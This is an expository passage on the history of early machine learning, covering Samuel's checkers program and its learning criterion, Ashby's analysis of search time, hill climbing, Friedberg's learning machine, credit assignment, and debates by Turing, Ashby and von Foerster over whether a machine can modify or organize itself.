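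In the example above, the backed-up score was 2. Suppose that one turn earlier the position had *P* = 0, *M* = 1 and *C* = −3. Its direct score was 2 − 3 = −1, so delta is 2 − (−1) = 3. Mobility should count for more and the centre for less. If the weight for mobility changes to 3 and the weight for the centre to 0.5, the earlier position scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The backed-up score changes too, because look-ahead uses the same weights. The four positions in the table now score 13, −5.5, 6.5 and 3, which gives a backed-up score of 3 and reduces delta from 3 to 1.5.

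Samuel's program changed the weights less directly. For each feature it kept a running correlation *r* between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta:

*r*′ = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N* if the signs agree, and *r*′ = *r* − (1 + *r*)/*N* if they differ.

*N* starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256, so a single result has less effect as experience accumulates. The first expression has the same form as the Bush and Mosteller rule, with *a* = 1/*N*, but it updates a feature's record instead of the probability of a response.

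The program gave the maximum weight to the feature with the highest correlation and set the other weights at lower powers of 2. If a correlation became negative, its weight changed sign. Small differences in correlation could produce large differences in weight. After 42 games in one series, the leading feature had a correlation of 0.45 and the next had 0.40, but the first had four times the weight.

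Bull describes the method as adjusting successive estimates of the final reward and traces the idea of learning these estimates from experience to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess.

In the early experiments, the program compared a saved score, computed with its old weights, to one computed with its new weights, and this made the weights oscillate. Samuel likened the problem to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He fixed it by having the program recompute the saved score after every change to the weights.

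### Alpha, Beta and the reserve list

Samuel had little success when the program learned while playing both sides, so he split it into two players. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept the same weights throughout. After each game, a neutral part of the program decided which player had won or was ahead. If it was Alpha, Beta took over Alpha's weights, and if it was Beta, Alpha received a black mark.

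The program usually set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero after three black marks. This drastic change was meant to free Alpha from what Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) calls a local peak, a set of weights that any small change makes worse, although better sets exist further away. Samuel could also manually return the program to an earlier state.

The program could also change which features it used. Samuel supplied 38 besides piece advantage, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, it put a mark against the active feature with the lowest correlation. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the one at the top. On average, this happened once every eight moves, and a rejected feature returned to use after 176 moves.

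Some features combined two others. For example, one might depend on whether a side was ahead in both mobility and control of the centre, which no weighted sum of the two separate features can express. Still, the program could only choose features from Samuel's list. He wanted it to invent its own, but had found no satisfactory way to do this.

### Where the criterion was

Delta drove nearly all the changes to the weights, but it cannot be the whole criterion because it measures only whether a position's direct score agrees with its score after look-ahead. If every weight were free to change, including the one for piece advantage, all of them could fall to zero. Every position would then score zero by both methods, so delta would always be zero. The program would make no further corrections, even though it had no basis for choosing a move.

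Samuel's procedure could not reach exactly this state, because it always gave the leading feature the maximum weight. But Samuel pointed out an equivalent danger in a footnote. The program might keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, and its forecasts would then be perfect but useless.

He prevented this by having the program compute piece advantage separately, with a fixed weight that learning could not change. Captures therefore changed the score whatever the other weights were, and the direct score could reflect those changes in advance only if other features helped to predict them. Samuel also doubled the correction to the correlations when delta included a change in the pieces, and quadrupled it when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss.

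The sign of the fixed weight was just as important. With the sign reversed, the program would try to lose its pieces, as in the game of give-away checkers, and learning would only make it better at losing them. Samuel regarded the sign as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task. (He and Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 about whose purposes a learning machine serves.)

The built-in criterion consisted of the fixed term for piece advantage and a test taken from the rules of checkers, under which a player who cannot move loses. The program ran this test separately from the weighted sum. Delta carried the results of the test and the piece-advantage term back to earlier positions. Games between Alpha and Beta provided a further check, but only after whole games, and an Alpha with useless weights would lose only if Beta's weights were better.

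### Two series of games

In the first series of tests, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally, and played 28 games against Beta. Samuel reported the results in groups of seven.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading feature | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 3 | 4 | At least 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8 to 14 | 6 | 1 | At least 8 | Steadily better, but still rather bad |
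| 15 to 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22 to 28 | 2 | 5 | At least 4 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha's wins and losses against Beta are a poor measure of its progress, because Beta copied Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. Alpha lost most of its last seven games, even though it was playing its best by then. The evidence of improvement comes mainly from the people who played against the program.

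Samuel called the learning surprisingly fast but erratic. At least 20 different features ranked first at some point, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed. He identified four causes of the erratic learning and changed the program to address each.

- A blunder by the opponent raised Alpha's score and led Alpha to credit its own earlier position. Samuel made the corrections smaller when delta was positive.
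- New features entered too often and became dominant on too little evidence. He cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32.
- The program ignored small values of delta, so credit went to the position just before a spectacular move instead of to the earlier ones that had prepared it. He let the comparison stretch over more moves until delta was large enough to count. He admitted that this could now place the credit too early, and Minsky later used the program to illustrate the general problem of assigning credit.
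- Beta could adopt bad weights after a lucky win by Alpha. He made adoption depend on a majority of wins.

In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The weights were much more stable, but the scores from the two series are not strictly comparable because Alpha had an easier opponent in the second. Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled adoption for some games.

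The program that adjusted its weights played differently from the one that stored positions. Its openings were weak and unconventional, but it soon learned a good middle game. When ahead in pieces, it usually won quickly, yet after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel proposed combining the two methods, perhaps by starting to store positions once the weights had settled.

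Samuel claimed that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. At 30 seconds a move and his average of 68 moves a game, those hours allow about 14 to 18 games, roughly the stage at which amateurs found the program tricky but beatable. Samuel was not a strong player, and he gave no score for games between himself and the program. The claim nevertheless became standard evidence in the argument over whether a machine can outdo its designer.

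Samuel's experiments showed, as the earlier machines had not, that a machine could learn from a sequence of choices without waiting for the final result to judge them. A bad result in the homeostat led only to a random change, whereas delta indicated which way to move each weight. Farley and Clark's network also made directed changes, but its program held the right direction for both training patterns from the start. Samuel's program had no list of correct scores or good moves. He deliberately left out standard openings, and when the program followed published games, it gave no special credit to the masters' moves. It generated its own targets by looking ahead, and about 20 of the 68 moves in a typical game led to a correction. Samuel still had to supply the rules, the look-ahead procedure and a long list of features.

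### The game against Robert Nealey

The program's most famous result came in 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. Samuel had arranged for the program to play a strong opponent because the editors of an anthology on artificial intelligence had asked him for a paper with an appendix on its best game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the game with comments from a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, who analysed the game with his much stronger checkers program, Chinook.

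IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in any of the leading tournaments. IBM's present account, *The games that helped AI evolve*, calls him only a self-described "checkers master". It also says the program played thousands of games against itself before the match, but the series that Samuel reported in 1959 included only dozens.

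According to Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move. He then moved the last man guarding his back row, which gave the program a free king and a forced win. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row. Samuel praised this in his notes as a masterstroke, but Chinook found that it gave Nealey another chance to draw, which he missed. Nealey wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending.

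A single win against a player who made two serious mistakes is weak evidence of the program's strength. It is even weaker evidence of learning, because the program already played a fair game by look-ahead alone and Nealey did not also play a version that had learned nothing, for comparison. In a rematch played by post the following year, Nealey won one of the six games and drew the other five. That result is better evidence of the program's strength, since it shows that the program could at least hold its own against him.

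The program did much worse against the best players. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, beat it in all four games they played by mail in 1965 but drew one hurried game across the board. Schaeffer instead describes the program losing all four games against Hellman and all four against his challenger, Derek Oldbury, in 1966.

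By then Samuel had a clearer view of the program's limits. It improved slowly but continuously by storing positions, and faster by adjusting the weights, but the second method soon reached a plateau because the list of features was inadequate. He had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world, but they could not explain what they knew in a way he could program. He had also made no progress in getting the program to find new features.

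## How long the search takes and which change deserves the credit

According to the general argument, wanted outputs become more probable the longer a machine runs, but none of the four premises limits how long it must run. If one setting in *N* is good, random redrawing takes *N* trials on average to find it, and each adjustable part the builder adds multiplies *N*. A machine can therefore satisfy all four premises and still not improve noticeably within a human lifetime.

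Ashby devoted the second half of his 1956 paper on the intelligence-amplifier, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, to this objection. Around 1960, Minsky and Selfridge worked on the related problem of how a machine that gets a useful evaluation of its behaviour can find out which of its many settings or decisions was responsible.

### A thousand components

Ashby considered problems whose answer has many components. An economic plan, for example, might have to specify the ratio of coal to oil production, the yearly investment in heavy industry and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages. If each of *n* components can take *k* values, there are *k*^*n* combinations.

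A thousand components with a hundred possible values each have 100^1000 = 10^2000 combinations. A machine that tested one combination a second would need about 3 × 10^1992 years to try them all. Testing a million every microsecond would reduce this to about 3 × 10^1980 years, a difference Ashby called "practically no change at all". But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take about 28 hours at one a second.

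Ashby also gave an example from chess, but he miscounted the moves. He supposed that each side has ten men with about six moves each, and put the number of possible moves at each step at 6^10. Two moves by each player then give 6^40 possibilities, which a machine testing a million a second would take nearly a billion billion years to search. His figure would be right if every man moved at every turn, but a chess player moves only one man at a time. There are therefore about 10 × 6 = 60 moves at each step and 60^4, or about 13 million, possibilities in total, which the same machine would test in about 13 seconds.

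### Four ways to shorten the search

Ashby stressed that *k*^*n* is an upper bound and gave several reasons why a real search might take much less time.

The machine can shorten the search by searching in a model. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams worked out on paper where an unknown planet must be to explain the irregular motion of Uranus. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in a few months, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. A model helps if its possibilities correspond to the real ones and the searcher can recognise a solution in it. Translating the problem into the model, searching there and translating the answer back must also take less time than a direct search. Ashby's economic problem would certainly need a model. If each trial were a policy in a real country and took a year to show its effect, even 100,000 trials would take 100,000 years.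 But a faster model only divides the search time by some factor, and in the example above a factor of a trillion made no practical difference.

Constraints save more, because they remove possibilities before the search begins. Four separate objects can move in space in 24 independent ways, but the four legs of a chair can move in only six, because they are joined together. Similarly, each independent equation that relates the components of a problem can remove one component from the search, since the machine can calculate its value from the others. If 990 such equations held among the thousand components, only ten would remain to be searched, and their 10^20 combinations would take the fast device about three years. For this to work, the designer must know the equations or build the machine so that it never tries a combination that breaks them.

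Ashby counted knowledge from earlier problems as another constraint. He imagined a board of 144 squares, 40 of them black, on which any black square is a solution. If the black squares are scattered at random, the search takes about 144/40 = 3.6 trials. Suppose instead that the board consists of blocks of 16 squares, some chequered and some entirely white. Two white squares in succession then tell the searcher to move four squares away, into a chequered block, where a black square turns up on the first or second trial. Ashby put the average for this search at about 2.4. His figure fits a board with five chequered blocks and four white ones. A search that starts in a chequered block takes 1.5 trials on average and one that starts in a white block takes 3.5, so the overall average is

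5/9 × 1.5 + 4/9 × 3.5 ≈ 2.4.

When a small change in a setting makes only a small change in the result, the machine can sample a few values, skip those in between, and often move directly toward the best one. Ashby's example was aircraft design, where the search is fairly quick as long as the aircraft's behaviour varies smoothly with the design, but slower near the speed of sound and at other points where it changes abruptly. He thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position, and he believed such jumps were less common in natural systems. Such continuity also requires a score with more than two values. In the theorem in the same paper, a condition is simply wanted or unwanted, so the machine cannot tell when it is getting closer.

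Ashby expected searching by components to save the most time. This works only if each component is judged separately and the right value of one does not depend on the values of the others. The homeostat did not meet the second condition, because a switch position that was good with one set of neighbours could be bad with another.

In intermediate cases, where a system consists of independent groups of components, the machine has to try every combination within a group but can deal with the groups one at a time. The next table gives the number of trials for a thousand components with a hundred values each.

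| Components in each group | Trials | Time at one a second | Time at a million per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 28 hours | A tenth of a microsecond |
| 2 | 5 million | 58 days | 5 microseconds |
| 5 | 2 × 10^12 | 63,000 years | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 10^22 | 3 × 10^14 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 10^2000 | 3 × 10^1992 years | 3 × 10^1980 years |

A fast model therefore makes a great difference when the groups are small, but almost none when everything depends on everything else.

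Dependence in one direction is less of an obstacle. If part P of a system affects part Q but Q does not affect P, the machine can settle P first and then search for a setting of Q that suits P. Ashby expected economies to have many temporary separations of this kind, like the ones in his multistable systems. He also took encouragement from Claude Shannon's work on relay circuits. A circuit that can compute every possible function of many variables needs impractically many parts, but the functions engineers want usually divide into simpler ones. The comparison with economies is only an analogy, and Ashby admitted that nobody had adequately explored how far it holds.

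### The lower bound

Suppose someone knows the right combination and will answer yes-or-no questions about it. The best question divides the remaining possibilities into two equal halves, so that either answer eliminates half of them. Among *N* possibilities, this takes about log₂ *N* questions. For Ashby's example the number is

log₂(100^1000) = 1,000 × log₂ 100 ≈ 6,644.

At one question a second, the search would take less than two hours. The solution can be written down in as many binary digits as there are questions in the search.

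To come near this bound, a machine needs a source of information that can rule out half of the possibilities at once. A criterion that applies only to the combination in use cannot do this, because its result is nearly always "reject", and a predictable result gives little information. If one value in a hundred is right, the first result carries about 0.08 bits, compared with one bit for a question that halves the possibilities. Turing's limit on teaching by reward follows from the same reasoning.

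Ashby concluded only that the upper bound was not enough to discredit his method. This is fair, but a search on a real problem could still take anywhere from 6,644 to 10^2000 steps, depending on the problem's structure.

### Hill climbing

*Hill climbing*, which keeps only the small changes that raise the score, is the most direct way to use continuity. In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", Minsky described it as a way to find good inputs for a sealed box when nobody knows the formula that connects the inputs to the output.

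For example, suppose the hidden formula for the score is 100 − (*x* − 3)² − (*y* − 5)². At *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, the score is 66. Raising *x* by 1 gives 71, a gain of 5, and raising *y* by 1 instead gives 75, a gain of 9. The machine therefore increases both, but *y* by more. It repeats this from the new point until no small change raises the score, at *x* = 3 and *y* = 5.

With a thousand settings, each step takes 1,001 measurements, one at the current point and one for each setting. If a hundred steps were enough, the search would take about 100,000 measurements, the same as Ashby's search by components, but the settings would not have to be independent. Minsky thought the method's great virtue was that adding settings of the same kind increases the work only in proportion to their number. In a variant he described, all the settings vary slightly at once. A unit for each setting correlates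 that setting's variations with changes in the score and slowly moves the setting in the direction that seems to help.

The machine must be able to determine which of two trials was better and then choose new trials that resemble the better one in a way related to success. Minsky called such a link between trials a *heuristic connection*. He admired Ashby's discussion of search time but doubted that ultrastability was useful, since it seemed to mean little more than searching until something stops the machine. The homeostat has no heuristic connection, because a switch's next position is unrelated to its last.

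A hill climber that gets stuck on a local peak needs a larger change, like the one Samuel's program made after three black marks. Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak was usually harder than escaping a local one. He and Selfridge had described the "mesa phenomenon", named after flat-topped hills, in their paper on learning in random nets. Most small changes to a setting have no effect on the score, and the rest change it a great deal. A machine that takes small steps therefore wanders over a flat region without learning anything, while steps large enough to leave the region are hardly different from random guesses.

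A combination lock with four dials of ten digits is an extreme case because it stays shut until all four digits are correct. A thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, 40 trials would be enough. The machine may therefore need a different score or a different kind of change that reveals partial progress.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, met this problem when he tried to make a computer improve its own program. In the summer of 1957 he used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". He published the first results in January 1958.

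1. The learner fills Herman's 64 program locations with instructions, at first at random.
2. Herman runs the program on a simple task. One such task was to compute the AND of two stored bits, which is 1 only if both are 1, and put the result in an assigned location.
3. The teacher determines whether the run succeeded.
4. After a success, the instructions in the program become more likely to appear again in the same locations.

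The learner thus looked for the best instruction for each location more or less separately. In Ashby's terms, it tried to search by components.

Friedberg reported limited success. The Harvard Crimson covered the work more enthusiastically in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, but he told the newspaper that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He compared himself to the first man who noticed that paper sticks to a comb, and his ultimate goal to the discovery of radio.

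The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times as long as expected from pure chance. It would have done better to write a new random program each time. One reason was the mesa phenomenon, in which correcting one of several wrong instructions usually leaves a program as useless as before. A machine that changes one instruction at a time therefore spends many trials on near copies of a program that does not work.

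The other reason was that instructions work only in combination. Suppose a program needs two instructions, and the machine can put A or C in the first location and B or D in the second. A followed by B works, and so does C followed by D, but the other two combinations fail. If the machine tries all four equally often, each instruction succeeds half the time. Their scores are therefore equal and cannot be used to choose between them, even though half of the programs work.

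In the AND task with random input bits, a program that always leaves 0 in the assigned location gives the right answer three times out of four. A learner that rewards every successful run will therefore often strengthen instructions that do nothing useful.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the system by changing how it generated and reinforced programs and, in some runs, supplying useful instructions at the start. They also ran machines without the scoring mechanism for comparison, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. After these changes the system was still slightly worse than chance. Minsky rejected their conclusion because he thought each improvement had merely made the steps larger, bringing the machine closer to random search.

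The scoring may have helped that machine, since it was compared with the same machine without scoring. But the machine was slower than chance, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement was a good way to find programs. Successful outputs did become more frequent, but the machine would have reached them sooner without the mechanism meant to help.

Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they divided problems into parts and took the parts in order of difficulty. Dividing a problem this way can greatly shorten the search. If one random program in 300,000 performs a given task, and one in 300,000 performs a second, unrelated task, a search for a program that does both takes about 300,000² = 90 billion trials. Searching for one and then the other takes about 600,000. Minsky pointed out that their work on divided problems did not use reinforcement.

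Random changes to programs can succeed when the score reflects partial progress. STOKE, a system described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), searches for correct machine code this way. As the error score fell during a search, the program contained more of the instructions in the final correct version. The method has trouble with complex computations that end in a single yes-or-no value, because the score then doesn't reflect partly correct work. Friedberg's machine had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

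### Interference between trained responses

Networks such as Farley and Clark's spread each response over many connections, so changing one weight usually has a small effect, and the score is less likely to stay flat as the weights change. But different responses then share the same weights, so training one can damage another.

To see how much, suppose that training a response adds 1 to some of a network's *W* weights and subtracts 1 from the others, and that the patterns for different responses are unrelated. The first response then gets a signal of strength *W* from its own training. Training *n* − 1 other responses adds random interference of about √((*n* − 1)*W*). With 180 connections, roughly the number in Farley and Clark's network, training one other response causes interference of about 13, against a signal of 180. With 180 other responses, the interference is as strong as the signal,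 and the first response is no longer reliable.

More connections therefore allow more responses, but only if the responses can contribute separately to the weights. Minsky accepted that the connections in some networks were independent enough for a trainer to divide credit equally among them, but he thought such networks were correspondingly weak at solving problems. When a machine reasons in several stages, its decisions depend on each other, as Friedberg's instructions did.

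Minsky also saw that a machine may have trouble discarding something it has learned. Once it has selected certain properties as important, it may describe all its later experience in terms of them. If it then finds better properties, it has to translate its old records or abandon them. He therefore considered the choice of early training problems especially important.

### Credit in a long game

The result of a game may depend on a series of decisions. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of them deserve credit or blame. Minsky imagined a win that involved a million decisions and asked whether each should get a millionth of the credit. He thought many people working on random networks did not appreciate how urgent this problem was.

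The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose a checkers program wins 51% of its games when it makes a certain choice and 50% when it makes the alternative. To distinguish the two with reasonable confidence, it must play about 20,000 games with each choice, which makes the difference of one percentage point twice its standard error. At the pace of Samuel's program, about 34 minutes a game, 40,000 games would take more than two and a half years of continuous play. If the choice matters a tenth as much, the program needs a hundred times as many games. It can study many choices in the same games, but each choice tends to matter less when more of them affect the result.

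Samuel avoided most of this delay by comparing successive scores during the game. Newell had proposed rewarding a machine for reaching intermediate goals, and Minsky agreed that a machine needs such local measures of success.

Minsky also considered how a machine might learn to reward itself. In this scheme, called *secondary reinforcement*, a unit learns which signals have usually come before a reward and then treats those signals as rewards too. A chess machine might come to treat capturing a queen as a reward. If the new rewards can pass their value back to earlier signals, the machine can learn a long chain of steps. But this creates a feedback loop that must be kept stable, and Minsky warned that the machine's values might drift until they no longer served it well. If a second unit predicted the results of actions, the machine could use the same evaluations to judge an action before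 taking it.

These methods work only if the machine sometimes reaches a reward. Minsky therefore wanted to train it on a graded series of problems. The machine must be able to solve the first with its initial resources, and each later one by combining a few methods it has already learned. He thought the only alternatives were to give it advanced abilities from the beginning or to let it explore on the scale of biological evolution. Some evidence came from the Logic Theory program of Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, which searched for proofs in logic and seemed quite sensitive to the order of its problems. A graded series is a substantial form of help, since whoever arranges it must know which skills will be useful later.

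Minsky thought that, for harder problems, a machine must analyse the structure of the whole problem and make a plan. *Programs for Machine Learning* (1962) took the same view. It proposed a team of routines connected by feedback loops, but warned that rules for improving the search one step at a time would fail on complex problems unless another mechanism provided guideposts. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps, with ten choices at each. A blind search has 10^12 sequences to try. Three guideposts that divide the route into four stretches of three steps reduce this to 4 × 10^3 = 4,000, provided the machine can recognise each one and all three lie on a route to the solution.

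Minsky came to doubt that gradual reinforcement should be central to intelligent machines. He thought the more intelligent a learner is, the more often it should draw a definite conclusion from a single experience, such as rejecting a hypothesis or changing a goal.

Later methods made gradual learning much more efficient. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, calculates how every weight in a layered network affects the error without varying the weights one at a time. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in general form in 1988, developed Samuel's idea of using a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Neither method helps much when small changes have no effect on the error, or when the machine almost never reaches a reward.

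## Whether a machine can modify itself

Much of the early literature describes machines that change themselves, though in each device one part changes another. The homeostat's switches changed the connections between its needles, and Farley and Clark's modifier changed the weights of a network. Turing and Ashby both argued that, strictly speaking, a machine cannot modify itself, but neither concluded from this that machines cannot learn.

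### Turing's objection and his repair

In "Intelligent Machinery", Turing distinguished two ways of interfering with a machine from outside. "Screwdriver interference" replaces its parts, while "paper interference" only gives it information that alters its behaviour. The difference matters little for a universal machine, because paper interference alone can make it do another machine's work.

He then called talk of a machine changing its own instructions "a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. By his definition, a machine is the relation between its possible configurations at one moment and at the next. Such a relation is an abstraction, like a multiplication table, and cannot change over time.

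Suppose a lamp flashes once at each of the first ten presses of a button and twice at every later press. The lamp must contain some kind of counter. If the counter's reading is part of the configuration, a single rule covers every press. Someone who watches only the button and the lamp will think that the rule changed at the eleventh press.

Turing addressed the problem by dividing a machine's operations into two classes, normal and self-modifying. As long as the machine performs only normal operations, we regard it as unaltered. He warned that the idea would be of little interest unless one made the division very carefully. He had in mind a computer like the ACE, which would hold instructions in large parts of its store. If the machine's own operations alter those instructions, people will naturally say that it has modified itself.

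A test based on stored instructions, taken literally, picks out the wrong machines. Programmers of the time often had a program alter the addresses in its own instructions so that the same few lines could work through a long list. Such a program modifies itself thousands of times without learning anything. Samuel's checkers program did learn, but its learning changed only weights, stored scores and the choice of features. For the argument about self-improvement, it is more useful to separate changes to the settings, whether numbers or instructions, from all other changes.

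Turing returned to the point in 1950 because he expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever its history, so they cannot change, yet learning seems to change them. Turing agreed that these rules never change, but said that learning changes other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and valid only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while ordinary laws change.

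### Ashby's argument

Ashby had started from the opposite position in 1947, when he called a machine "self-organizing" if it was determinate and yet could undergo spontaneous changes of internal organisation. Some people thought these two properties were incompatible, but he saw much evidence that the nervous system had both.

Ashby's solution relied on his step-functions. A passage of *Design for a Brain*, reproduced in *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* (Berrisford, 2019), describes two variables, A and B, and a third, S, that jumps between two values. An experimenter who ignores S finds that A and B follow one pattern of behaviour at some times and another at other times. The organisation of A and B appears to change, but all three variables together follow one pattern throughout.

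Ashby (1962) drew a more negative conclusion from the same idea. *Principles of the self-organizing system* distinguishes two meanings of "self-organizing". In the first, which Ashby found straightforward, separate parts become joined, as when nerve cells in an embryo grow connections. In the second, the one relevant to self-improvement, a system changes from bad behavior to good. *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes his conclusion about this second meaning: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense."

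The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the reasoning in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The organization of a system is the rule that takes each present state to the next one.
2. A self-organizing system would have to change this rule.
3. Suppose the rule depends on the system's state, so that it does one thing in some states and another in the rest. That is just a different fixed rule from the one we first had in mind.
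4. Suppose instead that the rule depends on an input from outside. The organization then changes with the input, but the system has not organized itself.
5. If we count the source of the input as part of the system, step 3 applies to the larger system.

Ashby concluded that a machine can appear to organize itself only if it is coupled to a second machine. The "self" must then be enlarged to include this second machine, which had been an outside agent. The agent need not be a person, or even complicated; in the homeostat it was a set of stepping switches. Jeffrey Goldstein makes the same point in his introduction to the 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, attributing the homeostat's new behaviour purely to an upper level that reorganized the lower one at random.

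### One machine, two descriptions

Let *c* be a machine's setting and *x* the rest of its state. For each setting there is a rule *f*_*c*, so that

*x*′ = *f*_*c*(*x*),

where a prime marks the value at the next step. If the setting never changes, *f*_*c* is the machine's organization in Ashby's sense. Now let the setting change according to the result, by a rule *h*:

*c*′ = *h*(*c*, *x*′).

It is natural to say that the machine began with one rule and replaced it with another. But we can also substitute the first expression into the second and write a single rule for the pair:

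*F*(*c*, *x*) = (*h*(*c*, *f*_*c*(*x*)), *f*_*c*(*x*)).

Everything on the right was there at the start, so *F* never changes. This holds even if the machine has a random element. The state can include a list of random numbers and the machine's place in it, much as Ashby wired random values into the homeostat's switches. Alternatively, *F* can assign fixed probabilities to the possible next states.

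In this example, only setting 3 of the four-setting machine from the first section is good. In the following run, the machine draws setting 2 twice, then 4, then 3.

| Trial | Result | Changing rule: the rule in use | Fixed rule: the pair after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unwanted | *f*₂ | (2, unwanted) |
| 2 | Unwanted | *f*₂ | (4, unwanted) |
| 3 | Unwanted | *f*₄ | (3, unwanted) |
| 4 | Wanted | *f*₃ | (3, wanted) |
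| 5 | Wanted | *f*₃ | (3, wanted) |

In the first description the machine has modified itself twice, from *f*₂ to *f*₄ and then to *f*₃. In the second it has applied *F* five times, with the same results.

The probabilities agree too. In the first description, as in the earlier calculation, the machine still has a bad rule on trial *n* with probability (3/4)^*n*. In the second, let *q*_*n* be the probability that the pair contains the good setting on trial *n*. The fixed rule keeps that setting once it has it and otherwise reaches it one time in four, so

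*q*_(*n*+1) = *q*_*n* + (1 − *q*_*n*)/4.

The probability of a bad setting therefore shrinks by a quarter at each step. It starts at 3/4, so it is again (3/4)^*n*. No experiment on the machine could distinguish between the two descriptions.

A machine might also change *h*, the way it searches. One can then treat whatever selects *h* as another setting and write a larger fixed rule that includes it. Samuel's program did this in a small way when it gave each new result less weight as its experience grew, following a schedule written into the program. When Samuel rewrote the correction procedure between his two series of games, the change came from outside the program, so only a system that included Samuel could be said to have made it.

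### What remains of the claim

The objection implies that no machine can depart from the rule it started with. The complete rule, the starting state, the inputs and any random draws together account for every change in the machine's behaviour. The objection also implies that self-modification is not a special power that some machines have and others lack, because any machine with memory can seem to modify itself if an observer leaves part of the memory out of the description.

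The general argument still holds because its premises don't involve a self. They require that a result affect a setting and that the setting affect later results. Ashby's 1956 theorem already had this form, with one fixed step that updates the state and the setting together. Its proof doesn't require a change of organization in the sense he later gave that term.

But the boundary still matters for premise 2, which places the criterion inside the machine. Farley and Clark's simulated network satisfies the premise only together with its modifier. Likewise, Friedberg's Herman satisfies it only together with the simulated learner and teacher. Turing trained his P-type machine by hand, so its enlarged "self" would have to include Turing.

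Ashby went on to argue that selection needs only a fixed rule. In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, he wrote that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium. A marble in a bowl, for example, ends at the bottom. Shalizi objects that not every determinate system goes to equilibrium, since some chaotic systems wander over nearly all the states open to them. Equilibrium alone selects only what is stable, so a designer who wants a particular outcome has to make that outcome the stable one, as Ashby had required in 1956.

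### From a title in 1947 to the conferences

Shalizi also doubts that most people who speak of self-organization mean a change in the governing rule. The history of the term supports his doubt. In another notebook, *self organization*, he too traces the term to Ashby in 1947. According to the bibliography at ashby.info, Ashby also used it that year in the title of a paper on the cerebral cortex. Others credit the term to Farley and Clark, who applied it to a network that became organized through training. That attribution goes back at least to a 1962 preface by Marshall Yovits, which Principia Cybernetica Web cites.

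By the end of the decade the term was the name of a research field with its own meetings. Yovits and Scott Cameron edited the papers of a symposium on self-organizing systems held in Chicago in May 1959. The University of Illinois held another at Allerton Park on 8 and 9 June 1961, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. *Principles of self-organization* (von Foerster and Zopf, 1962) contains the transactions of that symposium, including Ashby's paper. In September 1961 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask gave the invited paper *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems* (Pask, 1961) in Namur, Belgium. Another conference followed in Chicago in 1962.

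These researchers formed a small circle. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in the late 1950s. Ashby joined its staff, and Pask visited regularly.

### Von Foerster's two envelopes

In his address to the Chicago symposium on 5 May 1959, von Foerster argued, "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" He feared that this thesis might hurt the sponsors' feelings. The address opens his collected essays, *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003).

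His argument used entropy, a physical measure of disorder, and a small universe that nothing can enter or leave, made up of a self-organizing system and its environment. As the system organizes itself, its entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the whole universe cannot fall, so the environment's entropy must rise by at least as much. If any of the processes are irreversible, the universe's total entropy rises.

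Von Foerster then drew the envelope tightly around the system, to meet the objection that what happens in the rest of the universe should not count against the system. This isolates the system, so its entropy cannot fall, and any irreversible process inside it raises its entropy. A smaller region within the system may still become more orderly, but an envelope around that region gives the same result, and the argument can be repeated until nothing is left that could organize itself.

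He still kept the term for a system in constant contact with an environment that supplies it with energy and order. Ashby's argument is different because it would hold even if energy were unlimited. Both concluded that the system must include more than the part that seems to organize itself, and according to Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby too redefined a self-organizing system in 1960 as an organism together with its environment.

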